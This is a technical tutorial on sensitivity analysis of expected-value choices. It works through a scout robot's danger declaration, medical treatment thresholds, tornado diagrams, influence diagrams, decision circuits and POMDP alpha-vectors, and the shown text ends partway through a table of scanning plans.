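# Sensitivity analysis of expected-value decisions: which beliefs and goals a planning agent's choice depends on

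## How a planning agent chooses, and what it means for a choice to depend on something

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a decision would change if the numbers behind it were different. It suits any decision-maker, human or artificial, that chooses by expected value. For each available action, such a decision-maker averages the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and then picks the action with the highest average. The probabilities express what it believes about the world, and the values express its goals and their relative importance. Nearly all of these numbers are estimates, and a large error in one may leave the choice unchanged while a small error in another reverses it.

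Sensitivity analysis developed in decision analysis, which builds numerical models of hard choices in business, medicine and engineering. Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2012), in *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits*, describe it as essential to that field throughout its development. It reached artificial intelligence through planning. Classical planning programs looked for a sequence of actions that was certain to reach a goal. Decision-theoretic planning, surveyed by Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, looks for a course of action with high expected utility ("utility" is decision analysts' word for value). It allows for actions with uncertain effects, incomplete information, and problems that have no single well-defined goal. Such a planner has the same ingredients as a decision analyst's model, so we can ask the same questions about its numbers.

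### The parts of the model

*Intelligent Agents for Virtual Simulation of Human-Robot Interaction* describes an online game, built by Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, in which a person and a simulated robot search buildings for a hostage. The robot enters each building first, tests for dangerous chemicals and declares the building safe or unsafe. The person then follows to search it. The game runs on PsychSim, a program for simulating social agents. The example here uses a single building and round, made-up numbers, which are enough to show every step of the robot's calculation.

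A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment, and a *state feature* is one variable in that description. In the full game, the features include the positions of the robot, the teammate, the hostage and the chemicals, the health of the two people, and the time spent so far. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of features, so ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 states. With one building, the only feature hidden from the robot is whether the building holds a danger.

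The robot can take two *actions*, declaring the building "dangerous" or declaring it "safe". A *transition model* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. Planners usually add the Markov assumption that the present state contains everything from the past that would help predict the future. In the game, the robot's movements always succeed, but the effect of its declarations is uncertain because the teammate doesn't have to follow them. Suppose the teammate heeds a warning with probability q = 0.9. Heeding it means putting on protective gear, which takes 1 unit of time and removes the risk completely. If the teammate ignores the warning, they enter without gear. They always follow a declaration of "safe", which also means entering without gear. Entering a dangerous building without gear reduces the teammate's health by 10 units.

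An *observation* is evidence, such as a sensor reading, about the features the robot cannot see. The robot's chemical sensor sounds an alarm in 95% of dangerous buildings and 5% of harmless ones.

Finally, the agent needs a measure of how good a state is. The *reward* does this by adding up several separately measured goals:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is a *reward component*, and each w is the *reward weight* that sets how much that component counts. In the full game, the robot earns reward for rescuing the hostage, exploring the buildings and for its teammate's health, and it loses reward as time passes. Changing the weights changes the robot's priorities. Wang and colleagues point out that with a lower weight on health, the robot may let its teammate search risky places to try to find the hostage sooner. With a lower weight on time, it might keep taking readings until it was almost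 certain about a building. The one-building version keeps only health and time and gives both a weight of 1, so one unit of health is worth one unit of time.

Together these parts make up a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model, a set of possible observations, a sensor model that links observations to states, and a reward. It is called "partially observable" because the agent doesn't always know what state it is in, as it would in an ordinary Markov decision process.

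### From a reading to a belief

A robot that cannot see the danger has to act on a *belief*, the probability it gives to a state or to the value of a feature. Let p stand for its belief that the building is dangerous. Before the robot takes a reading, p is 5%. Then the alarm sounds, and Bayes' rule gives the new value:

P(danger | alarm) = P(alarm | danger) × P(danger) / P(alarm)

The denominator is the total probability of an alarm, true or false, which is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. The numerator is the probability of a true alarm, 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. So p rises to 0.0475 / 0.095 = 50%.

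Half of all alarms are false, even though the sensor's error rates are small, because harmless buildings are so much more common than dangerous ones. Out of 2,000 buildings, 100 are dangerous, and 95 of those set off the alarm. The other 1,900 are harmless, and 5% of them, also 95, set it off.

*Making Complex Decisions*, a textbook chapter on planning under uncertainty, gives the general form of the update for an agent that acts as well as observes:

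b′(s′) = α P(e | s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here b is the old belief, b′ is the new one, a is the action the agent has just taken, and e is the evidence it received. From right to left, the sum uses the transition model to update the old belief for the effects of the action. The next factor multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of the evidence in that state. The constant α rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the scout's case, taking a reading does not move any chemicals, so the sum leaves the 5% unchanged, and the rest of the formula is Bayes' rule as above.

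In this model, the best action depends only on the agent's current belief, not on the true state, which the agent has no access to. An alarm can therefore affect the robot's declaration only by changing p. Different histories of readings that end at the same p lead to the same declaration. If the sensor had stayed silent, p would have fallen from 5% to about 0.3%.

### From a belief to a choice

Given its current belief, the agent plans by *lookahead*. It uses its model to consider each action, every observation that might follow, each action it could take next, and so on for a fixed number of steps. Then it works backwards from the ends of this tree, averaging the values of branches for possible observations and taking the highest value among branches for its own actions. Because later choices can depend on earlier observations, an action's value includes the benefit of the information it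 would bring.

The agent looks ahead a fixed number of steps to limit computation. With |A| actions and |E| possible observations, an exhaustive search to depth d takes time proportional to |A|ᵈ × |E|ᵈ. With two actions and two observations, there are 64 branches at three steps and more than a million at ten. The scout robot in the game uses this bounded search and starts afresh from its current beliefs each time, so it doesn't have to work out in advance what to do under every belief it might hold.

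For the single building, one step is enough. The expected reward of each declaration, in each of the two possible states, is as follows.

| | Building is dangerous | Building is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Declare "dangerous" | −q − 10(1 − q) = −1.9 | −q = −0.9 |
| Declare "safe" | −10 | 0 |

Weighting the first column by p and the second by 1 − p gives the *expected value* of each action:

EV(dangerous) = −q − (1 − q)10p = −0.9 − 0.5 = −1.4

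EV(safe) = −10p = −5

In the first line, 0.9 is the expected cost of the gear. The remaining 0.5 is the one-in-ten chance that the teammate ignores the warning, times the one-in-two chance that there is a danger inside, times the 10 units of health lost if both happen. Both totals are negative because the model counts only losses. The robot declares the building dangerous because that has the smaller expected loss.

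How much less is the *decision margin*, the expected value of the chosen action minus that of a *contrast action*. The contrast is usually the second-best action, and with two actions there is no other candidate:

EV(dangerous) − EV(safe) = q(10p − 1) = 0.9 × 4 = 3.6

Compared with saying "safe", a warning makes a difference only if the teammate heeds it, which is why q multiplies the rest of the expression. If the teammate heeds it, the warning prevents an expected loss of 10p but causes a loss of 1.

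### Value sensitivity and decision sensitivity

The robot based its choice on a handful of numbers, but it isn't obvious what it means for the choice to depend on one of them. Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, list the lack of a formal definition of "sensitivity" among the limitations of the usual methods. Bhattacharjya and Shachter ask separately how the value changes as one parameter varies and over what range of that parameter the current best strategy stays the best. The first question concerns *value sensitivity*, which is how much an action's expected value changes when an input changes, and the second concerns *decision sensitivity*, which is how readily the choice itself changes.

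The two can differ greatly, as in the scout robot example. We vary q, the chance that the teammate listens, and p, the belief that there is danger, one at a time, holding the other at its current value.

| Input | Effect on EV(dangerous), per unit | Effect on EV(safe), per unit | Effect on the margin, per unit | Can it flip the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | +4 | 0 | +4 | No, at any q above 0 |
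| p | −1 | −10 | +9 | Yes |

Both inputs are probabilities, so one unit is the whole range from 0 to 1. Increasing q from 0 to 1 raises the value of "dangerous" from −5 to −1, while increasing p from 0 to 1 lowers it only from −0.9 to −1.9. An analyst who looked only at the value of the chosen action would conclude that q mattered four times as much as p.

That ranking is reversed for the choice. If the teammate heeds only one warning in ten, the margin drops to 0.4, and at one in a hundred it drops to 0.04, but "dangerous" is still the better declaration. At q = 0 the teammate ignores every warning, so both declarations lead to the same unprotected entry and the robot has no reason to prefer either. Lowering q therefore shrinks the margin towards zero but never makes it negative. Lowering p can change the choice. After a silent sensor, with p at 0.3%, the margin is about −0.88 and the robot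 declares the building safe.

Raising p, the chance of danger, lowers the value of both declarations, but it lowers the value of "safe" ten times as fast. So p has little effect on the value of "dangerous" but a large effect on the decision, which depends on the margin between the two values and can't be judged from one value alone. The margin's slope isn't enough to judge it either, since q moves the margin by 4 per unit and still cannot flip the choice. An input can flip the choice only if the margin changes sign within the range the input could really take, as it does for p at 0.1.

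Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, give a case with higher stakes. Earlier studies in Switzerland had identified three possible underground sites for nuclear waste. One criterion for choosing among them was erosion, measured as the probability that the repository would lie exposed at some time in the next million years. That probability stayed uncertain even after experts from several fields had assessed it in detail. Some of the factors behind it may change the probability substantially without changing which site ranks first, perhaps because they affect all three sites alike. Other factors may have a smaller effect on the probability but be more likely to change which site ranks first. Further geological work should focus on this second group, but an analysis that ranks factors by their effect on the probability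 would prioritize the first group.

Value sensitivity is also specific to each action. In the table above, q affects the value of "dangerous" but not the value of "safe". Straub and colleagues show the same thing with three alternative protection systems of uncertain strength, where the first system's strength affects the losses only if that system is built. So it makes little sense to ask how sensitive "the outcome" is to an input without specifying the action.

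Decision sensitivity also depends on which actions are available. Suppose the robot has a third action, barring the door, with a fixed value of −2. With p at 0.5, the value of saying "dangerous" is 4q − 5, which exceeds −2 only when q is above 0.75. At q = 0.9 the robot still gives its warning, but if the teammate were less attentive and q fell below 0.75, it would bar the door instead. The claim that q cannot flip the decision holds for the original two actions but may not hold when others are added.

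Whether a choice is sensitive to an input also depends on how far that input could plausibly be wrong. In *Primer on Medical Decision Analysis*, Krahn, Naglie and colleagues (1997) call a result sensitive to a variable if some plausible value of that variable would make a different strategy the best. Someone who is sure that p lies between 0.3 and 0.7 can therefore regard the robot's warning as robust, but someone who suspects that the sensor is broken cannot.

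A flip may also matter very little, because the two actions are by definition almost equally good near the point where the choice flips. If the true p were 0.09, a warning would be the wrong declaration, but it would leave the team only 0.09 units worse off than the right one. In *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, Felli and Hazen (1998) object that the measures then common in medicine considered only how likely the decision was to change and ignored how much the change was worth.

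### What the measures are for

The oldest use of sensitivity analysis is finding mistakes in the model. Krahn and colleagues quote the saying "All trees have bugs" and recommend sensitivity analysis as the main tool for catching them. Their example is a decision tree for suspected giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries. It compares treating every patient with the drug prednisone, treating nobody, and taking a biopsy first. When they increased the harm done by a biopsy, the value of treating everyone fell, even though nobody in that strategy has a biopsy. The error came from a capital letter in a variable name. In another plot, drug complications reduced the value of the biopsy strategy as much as the value of treating everyone, although only 40% of the patients in the biopsy strategy took the drug. The modeller had forgotten to exempt patients with negative biopsies from the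 complications.

Value sensitivity was a poor guide to the robot's choice, but it works well for finding errors in the model. The value of declaring "safe" should not change with q, because q describes how the teammate responds to warnings. If a plot shows that it does change, someone has probably applied the chance of being ignored to both declarations by mistake.

Decision analysts also use the measures to settle disagreements. SmartOrg's *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021) gives the example of a firm called Positronics deciding what to bid for a contract. A bid of $500,000 is best if the firm puts the probability of low production costs at 50%, and it remains best down to about 40%. Below that, a bid of $700,000 is best. Two managers who put the probability at 45% and 70% can therefore agree on the bid without establishing which of them is right.

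A third use of sensitivity analysis is to explain an artificial agent's choices to the people affected by them, most of whom did not build its model. Boutilier and colleagues note that an analyst will often craft a model by hand and leave out whatever seems irrelevant, whereas AI planners have to serve users who lack that expertise. Such a user may reasonably want to know why the robot said "dangerous". PsychSim at first answered such questions by displaying the agent's whole expected-value calculation as a tree with branches that users could expand. The tree was complete but so large that it often hid what was important. Wang and colleagues therefore used sensitivity analysis to identify the beliefs, observations and goals that the decision was most sensitive to. Their robot can use the result to decide whether to justify a declaration by the time it saves or by the teammate's health. At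 that stage, their only evidence that such highlighting helps people was anecdotal, from earlier applications in modelling and tutoring.

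## Finding the point at which a decision flips

The scout stops warning its teammate when its belief in danger falls below p = 0.1. A routine calculation produces that number, and it works for any belief or weight in an expected-value model:

1. Pick one of the rejected actions as the contrast action.
2. Write the decision margin as a function of one input, holding every other input at its current value.
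3. Set the margin to zero and solve.
4. Keep the solution only if it lies within the range the input can take and the margin changes sign there. Such a value is a *critical point*.
5. Repeat for every other rejected action.
6. Report the interval from the nearest critical point below the current value to the nearest one above it. If there is none on one side, the interval runs to the end of the range.

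With "safe" as the contrast action, the margin is 0.9(10p − 1). This is zero at p = 0.1, so the warning stands for any p from 0.1 to 1. To vary the weights, we first have to put them back into the formula, since both were 1 and dropped out. If w_h is the weight on health and w_t the weight on time, the margin is

q(10p·w_h − w_t)

At p = 0.5, this reaches zero when w_t is 5 times w_h. The ratio is currently 1, so the scout would have to care five times as much about time, relative to health, before it changed its declaration. Only the ratio matters, because doubling both weights doubles every expected value and leaves their order unchanged.

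Step 5 is easy to skip. Suppose the robot can also bar the door, with the fixed value of −2 from before. At p = 0.5 the three values are −1.4 for "dangerous", −2 for barring the door and −5 for "safe". Barring the door is the second-best action, but it would overtake the warning only at p = 1.1, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. An analyst who compared the warning with only the second-best action would therefore conclude that p could not flip the choice. But "safe", the worst of the three at p = 0.5, overtakes the warning when p falls to 0.1. For q, the flip at 0.75 does come from the second-best action, barring the door.

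When the margin is a straight line, you can find the flip from its present value m and its slope k. If an input is now at x₀, the decision flips at x₀ − m/k, which for p is 0.5 − 3.6/9 = 0.1. *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (van der Gaag and Renooij, 2001) applies the same idea to models that output a most likely diagnosis rather than an action. Its *admissible deviation* is the pair of distances an input can move down and up before the answer changes, with ∞ where the input can reach the end of its range without changing the answer. With only the two declarations available, the scout's p has the deviation (0.4, ∞) and q has (∞, ∞). Van der Gaag and Renooij contrast this with the more common measure, the slope at the current value, which alone doesn't locate the flip.

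The margin depends nonlinearly on some inputs. The belief p came from Bayes' rule, so it depends on the sensor's error rates and on how common dangerous buildings are, all of which appear in the denominator. This denominator, the total probability of an alarm, is positive and the same for every action, so we can multiply the margin by it without changing the sign, then find the flip by solving a linear equation. The false-alarm rate would have to rise from 5% to 45% before the scout ignored an alarm. Alternatively, the detection rate would have to fall from 95% to 10.6%, or the share of dangerous buildings from 5% to 0.58%.

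### The treatment threshold in medicine

Doctors know this calculation as the treatment threshold. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published it in 1975, for a physician who must decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate it with two quantities. B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If p is the probability of disease, the margin in favour of treatment is pB − (1 − p)H, which is zero at

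p = 1 / (1 + B/H)

The scout's warning is a treatment in this sense. In a dangerous building it raises the expected value from −10 to −1.9, so B is 8.1. In a harmless one it lowers the expected value by 0.9, so H is 0.9. The ratio B/H is 9 and the threshold is 1/10, as before. The teammate's attentiveness, q, doesn't affect the threshold because B is 9q and H is q, so the ratio is 9 whatever q is.

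The probability threshold for acting is low when the benefit of acting is large relative to the harm. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* gives the example of malaria, which clinicians may treat even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly. But they want to be nearly certain that a suspicious lung lesion is cancer before starting chemotherapy.

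Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi list the 1975 model's strong assumptions in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*: the patient has one particular illness or doesn't, an effective treatment exists, and the treatment does the same harm to the sick and the well. They also note that Pauker and Kassirer thought the model usable without exact values for the benefits, costs and probability of illness. This is reasonable, since a physician only has to know whether the probability of illness is above or below the threshold.

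*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds a diagnostic test to the decision, which creates two thresholds for the probability of disease. The physician should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test and act on the result between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test as well as on the treatment.

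The formula fails if B or H changes with p. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a common case, in which doctors define the disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent. For example, a recurrent blood clot is both the diagnosis and the harm, so including it in both the probability and the utilities counts it twice. They avoid this by treating the underlying condition as certain and finding a threshold for the risk of the event, which equals the harm of treatment divided by the fraction of events it prevents. Suppose a drug caused serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevented 80% of clots. It would be worth taking above a recurrence risk of 2.5% for a patient who minded a bleed and a clot equally, or 5% for one who minded a bleed twice as much. The threshold is proportional to the reward weight on bleeds relative to clots, just as the scout's threshold for p is one-tenth of the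 ratio of its time weight to its health weight.

### One-way plots, two-way plots and tornado diagrams

A *one-way plot* has one input on the horizontal axis, expected value on the vertical axis and a line for each action. For p, the gently falling "dangerous" line crosses the steep "safe" line at p = 0.1, where both are worth −1. The slope of a line shows value sensitivity, and the distance to the nearest crossing where the highest line changes shows decision sensitivity. Crossings below the highest line don't affect the decision, because they only reorder actions the agent would reject.

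Bhattacharjya and Shachter plot an example in which a friend can pay for a weather report before deciding whether to take an umbrella. She puts the probability of sunshine at 0.6. Buying the report and following it is her best strategy as long as that probability is between 0.44 and 0.84. Outside that range, she is sure enough of the weather to decide without the report.

A *two-way plot* puts two inputs on the axes and divides the plane into regions according to which action is best. With p on the horizontal axis and the weight ratio r = w_t/w_h on the vertical axis, the scout's boundary is the line r = 10p. It warns below the line and declares the building safe above it. At the current values, p = 0.5 and r = 1, it warns. Lowering p to 0.3 or raising r to 4 wouldn't change that choice, but doing both would, since 4 is more than 10 × 0.3. Two one-way plots, each varying one input from its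 current value, would not show this change.

A *tornado diagram* covers many inputs but varies only one at a time. Each input has a horizontal bar that spans the values resulting from its low and high settings. The bars are ordered from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom, which gives the diagram its funnel shape. Here are the figures for a tornado diagram of the value of "dangerous", with "safe" as the only alternative and made-up ranges for four inputs.

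| Input | Range | Value of "dangerous" | Length of bar | Margin over "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the teammate listens, q | 0.5 to 1 | −3.0 to −1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 to 4.0 |
| Weight on time | 0.5 to 2 | −0.95 to −2.3 | 1.35 | 4.05 to 2.7 |
| Belief in danger, p | 0.05 to 0.9 | −0.95 to −1.8 | 0.85 | −0.45 to 7.2 |
| Weight on health | 0.5 to 2 | −1.15 to −1.9 | 0.75 | 1.35 to 8.1 |

The bar for p is only the third longest, although p is the only input that can flip the choice within its range. A tornado diagram drawn this way holds the action fixed. If we let the robot switch to "safe" when that is better, the bar for p grows only to 1.3 and is still the third longest.

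A tornado diagram of the margin is more useful, and p has the longest bar in it. The decision can flip only if a bar crosses zero, however long the bar is, so the diagram should show the zero line. The weight on health, for example, has the second-longest bar, at 6.75, but never brings the margin near zero.

### Which input is closest to flipping the choice?

Once each input has a critical point, we can rank the inputs by how far they are from it, though the order depends on how we measure distance. The next table includes the option of barring the door, so that q has a critical point too. The last column divides the change needed to flip the decision by the largest error that the robot's designer considers plausible. For illustration, I set that error at 2 percentage points for the share of dangerous buildings, 10 for q, 30 for the false-alarm rate and 20 for the detection rate.

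| Input | Now | Flips at | Change in points | Change in percent | Change in log-odds | Change ÷ plausible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous buildings | 5% | 0.58% | 4.4 | 88% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Chance that the teammate listens, q | 90% | 75% | 15 | 17% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 45% | 40 | 800% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Detection rate | 95% | 10.6% | 84 | 89% | 5.1 | 4.2 |

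The four measures put the inputs in four different orders. The share of dangerous buildings is closest to the value that would flip the decision when distance is measured in percentage points, q is closest in percent change and in log-odds, and the false-alarm rate is closest relative to its plausible error.

Percentage changes suit reward weights, which have no upper limit, but they can mislead when applied to probabilities. If q falls from 90% to 75%, it decreases by 17%. The same change raises the chance that the teammate ignores the warning from 10% to 25%, an increase of 150%.

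Log-odds avoid this problem. The log-odds of a probability x is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x), and swapping an event for its opposite changes only the sign. Under Bayes' rule, a given sensor reading adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of danger, so lowering the share of dangerous buildings from 5% to 0.58% is the same change in log-odds as lowering the belief after the alarm from 50% to 10%, even though the second change is about nine times as large in percentage points.

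The last column seems the best of the four for deciding whether to trust a choice, because a figure below 1 means that a plausible error could flip the decision. Its weakness is that someone has to guess the plausible errors. Accounting for uncertainty can matter a good deal. Leonelli and Ballester-Ripoll (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis of uncertain parameters in Bayesian networks*, treat all of a network's parameters as uncertain at once and measure how much each contributes to the variance of the output. On benchmark networks, their measures could differ significantly from those that vary one parameter at a time. The output is not a choice between actions, though, so this is evidence about value sensitivity.

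A decision may be more sensitive to a smaller reward weight than to the largest one, as Triantaphyllou and Sánchez warned in 1997. They call a criterion *important* if its weight is large and *critical* if a small change in its weight changes the result. Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues (1998) give an example in *Multi-Criteria Decision Making* that we can use to check this. Three alternatives have scores on four criteria, and the best alternative is the one with the highest weighted sum.

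| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 | |
| A1 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 30 | 21.5 |
| A2 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 22 |
| A3 | 30 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 20 |
| Change in weight that dethrones A2 | +0.033 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.08 | |
| The same in percent | 17% | 33% | 25% | 32% | |

(The original table has 10 in place of A3's two 5s, but the total of 20 and a later table in the same article require 5.) The bottom two rows follow from the procedure above, with the other weights unchanged. Criterion 3 has twice the weight of criterion 1, but its weight must change three times as much to alter the choice. It is the least critical of the four by absolute change but ranks second by percentage change, because the same change is a smaller fraction of a larger weight.

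### The nearest flip when several inputs move

In practice, several inputs are wrong at once. The *nearest flip* is the smallest joint change to the inputs that brings the margin to zero. A convenient way to measure a joint change is to divide the size of each input's change by a suitable unit, such as that input's plausible error, and take the largest result.

In the example with four criteria, A1 ties with A2 if the weights on criteria 1 and 4 each rise by 0.017 and the weights on criteria 2 and 3 each fall by 0.017, which keeps the total at 1. Changing only one weight would require a change at least twice as large. For the scout, lowering the weight on health by 67% and raising the weight on time by 67% produces the critical ratio of 5. Changing only one of them would require lowering the weight on health by 80% or raising the weight on time by 400%.

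Finding the nearest flip is a *linear programme* when three conditions hold. A linear programme minimises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities, and standard software solves even large ones reliably. The conditions are:

- The margin is linear in all the varying inputs together.
- The limits on the inputs are linear, such as "no weight is negative" or "the probabilities add up to 1".
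- The size of a joint change is either the largest of the scaled individual changes or their sum. (The ordinary straight-line distance involves squares, so it needs a quadratic programme instead.)

We then find the smallest number t for which the margin over a given rival can fall to zero or below without any input moving by more than t of its units. We solve this programme once for each rival and keep the smallest t.

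If the beliefs stay fixed, the margin is linear in the weights. If the weights stay fixed, the margin of a one-step choice is linear in the probabilities of the states. If both vary, the margin is no longer linear, because it contains products of beliefs and weights, such as 10p·w_h for the scout. For example, with the weight on time fixed at 1, the scout declares the building safe at p = 0.05 with a health weight of 1, and also at p = 1 with a health weight of 0.05. Halfway between these settings, where both inputs are 0.525, it gives a warning. Linear constraints could not produce this pattern, because if two points satisfy them, so does every point on the line between them.

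A change of variables can sometimes make the boundary straight. The scout's boundary is straight when we plot p against the ratio of the weights, because only one weight multiplies p. With several uncertain features and several reward components, usually no change of variables will do this. A search that varies the beliefs and the weights in turn can still find a flip, but it may miss the nearest one.

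Products of probabilities cause the same difficulty, as when an analyst varies the share of dangerous buildings and the detection rate together. Van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues note that analyses of Bayesian networks stop at one or two parameters, because varying more takes a lot of computation and gives results that are hard to interpret. They add that it isn't easy to predict from these small analyses how errors in many parameters will combine.

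### Influence diagrams and decision circuits

The formula for the scout's margin fits on one line, but finding the points where the decision flips in a model with dozens of variables requires software. Two families of methods find these points by reusing computations from solving the model.

An *influence diagram* is a graph with chance nodes for uncertain variables, decision nodes for choices and utility nodes for values. *Probabilistic decision graphs for optimization under uncertainty* (Jensen and Nielsen, 2013) describes a simple way to solve one. The method starts with the last decision and finds the best option for each set of facts the decision-maker might know by then. It replaces that decision with a chance node that follows the resulting policy, then moves to the decision before it, and so on back to the first.

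*Sensitivity analysis in influence diagrams* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2003) proposed a general algorithm for finding how sensitive the solution is to one parameter and how robust it is to joint changes in several. A textbook chapter, *Methods for Analyzing Decision Problems*, works through a method of this kind. The method relies on each option's expected utility at the last decision being linear in any single utility and a ratio of two linear functions in any single probability. Two points determine a line, so a utility requires solving the diagram only once more, with a new value, while a probability requires three extra solutions.

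The chapter's example is an oil wildcatter, someone who drills speculative wells. He thinks a hole has a 20% chance of being good. Drilling costs $60,000, and a good hole brings in $260,000, for a net gain of $200,000. For $5,000 he can buy a test that always detects a good hole but gives a false positive for 5% of bad ones. His best strategy is to test and to drill only if the result is positive, which has an expected value of $32,600. If the net gain were $150,000, the same strategy would be worth $22,600. Its value changes linearly with the net gain and reaches zero at $37,000, below which he should neither test nor drill.

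The chapter gives the stable range for the chance of a good hole as 8/203 to 3/13, or about 4% to 23%. At 23%, the only change is that the wildcatter would drill instead of walking away if he had skipped the test. But he still takes the test, and on the chapter's numbers testing remains better than drilling without a test until the chance of a good hole reaches 91%. The upper limit is therefore right for the complete strategy, which includes plans for situations that never arise, but far too low for what the wildcatter actually does.

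In the second approach, *decision circuits*, Bhattacharjya and Shachter turn an influence diagram into a network of additions, multiplications and maximisations, with the probabilities and utilities as inputs at the bottom. An upward pass selects the best options and computes the expected utility at the top. A downward pass then uses the chain rule to compute the partial derivative of that expected utility with respect to every input. For Bayesian networks without decisions, the *YODO algorithm* similarly computes all the sensitivities in a single pass.

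For a single decision, these derivatives are the slopes in the formula x₀ − m/k. Each option's expected utility is linear in each parameter, and the circuit gives the line's current height and slope. The upper limit of a parameter's stable range is the nearest point where the best option's line crosses one with a greater slope, and the lower limit is the nearest point where it crosses one with a smaller slope. Once the lines are known, finding all the ranges takes one comparison per parameter and option.

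With a sequence of decisions there may be too many strategies to list, so the algorithm only bounds the range in which the current strategy remains best. The strategy is certainly best inside a narrow interval and certainly not best outside a wide one. The two intervals differ because of decisions that the current strategy never reaches, like the wildcatter's choice after skipping the test. For the friend with the umbrella, the narrow interval for the probability of sunshine is 0.44 to 0.67 and the wide one is 0.44 to 0.89, while the true range is 0.44 to 0.84. Bhattacharjya and Shachter suggest using the bounds to spot parameters that may be critical, then finding their exact limits by binary search, which halves the remaining interval each time it solves the circuit. They derive the running times mathematically but demonstrate the method only on this small example, which doesn't show how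 tight the bounds are in large models.

Their stable ranges also assume a fixed attitude to risk. The utility function can be any smooth function that always increases with money, but it has to stay the same while the other inputs vary. *Three new sensitivity analysis methods for influence diagrams* (Bhattacharjya and Shachter, 2010) relaxes this for an exponential utility function, in which a single number sets the degree of risk aversion. In the paper's version of the oil problem, the owner of a field has a risk aversion of 0.002 per million dollars, and her best strategy is to test and then drill if the result is positive. At zero risk aversion she should drill without testing, and at 0.01 she should do neither. The paper's formula gives the value of any one strategy as risk aversion changes, without solving the model again. It doesn't show when another strategy becomes better, so finding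 the three strategies required solving the model at each level of risk aversion.

The scout adds up units of health and time, so it is risk-neutral. At p = 0.1 it is indifferent between a certain loss of 1 unit of time and a one-in-ten chance of losing 10 units of health. A risk-averse scout would prefer the certain loss and would keep giving warnings at somewhat lower values of p.

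## Why expected value is piecewise linear in beliefs and in reward weights

Finding a flip takes one division when the margin is a straight line, as it is for the scout's one-step choice. The problem is harder for a robot that can take another reading before it speaks, because what it says will depend on a reading it hasn't seen yet. But the expected value of any fixed plan, however long, is linear in the belief and also in the reward weights. The value of choosing the best plan is therefore the highest of many straight lines. This is a *piecewise-linear function*, made of linear pieces that meet at kinks, and the critical points are among those kinks.

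### A fixed plan gives a straight line

A *conditional plan* specifies a first action, then a next action for each observation that could follow, and so on to the last step. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) call it a policy tree and compute its value separately for each state the world might be in. If the true state is s, the plan is worth

α(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Σ P(e | s′) αₑ(s′)

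Here a is the plan's first action, e is an observation, and αₑ is the value of the rest of the plan after e. The first sum runs over next states and the second over observations. The *discount factor* γ is a number up to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. It is 1 for the scout.

The belief doesn't appear anywhere in this formula. The plan has already fixed what the robot will do after each reading, so only the true state affects how well it turns out. The list of values α(s), one per state, is the plan's *alpha-vector*. An agent with belief b receives α(s) with probability b(s), so the plan is worth the dot product α·b, a weighted sum and hence linear in b. An agent that picks the best plan for its belief gets

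V(b) = max α·b

with the maximum taken over all the plans. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, proved that this function is piecewise linear and convex whenever a finite number of steps remain. "Convex" means that it sags between any two of its points, as the highest of several lines always does. The sag has an intuitive explanation, which Kaelbling and colleagues give: an agent that is unsure of the state can't fit its actions to it, so it tends to earn less in the middle of the belief space than near the corners.

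With two states, each plan's expected value is a straight line over the probability of one state, from 0 to 1. With three, the belief space is a triangle, each plan's expected value is a flat plane above it, and V is a bowl-shaped surface made of flat facets. In general, two plans α and α′ tie where (α − α′)·b = 0, so flat boundaries divide the belief space into regions, each with one best plan.

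Real models have many states, so "raising the belief in danger" is ambiguous unless we specify how the other probabilities change. The usual reading keeps the relative probabilities fixed among the states with the danger, and likewise among the states without it. The agent's belief is then b = p·b₁ + (1 − p)·b₀, where p is the probability of danger, b₁ is the belief given danger, and b₀ is the belief given no danger. Each plan's value is still a straight line in p. Redistributing the probabilities differently would cross the same boundaries between plans at different places.

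### Letting the scout scan again

Suppose the scout can take one more reading after the alarm before it speaks, and that this reading takes 0.1 units of time. We assume the second reading errs independently of the first, which would be wrong for a sensor with a persistent fault. There are now six plans.

| Plan | Value if dangerous | Value if harmless | Value at belief p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare "dangerous" | −1.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 − p |
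| Declare "safe" | −10 | 0 | −10p |
| Scan, then follow the reading | −2.405 | −0.145 | −0.145 − 2.26p |
| Scan, then say "dangerous" anyway | −2 | −1 | −1 − p |
| Scan, then say "safe" anyway | −10.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 − 10p |
| Scan, then say the opposite | −9.695 | −0.955 | −0.955 − 8.74p |

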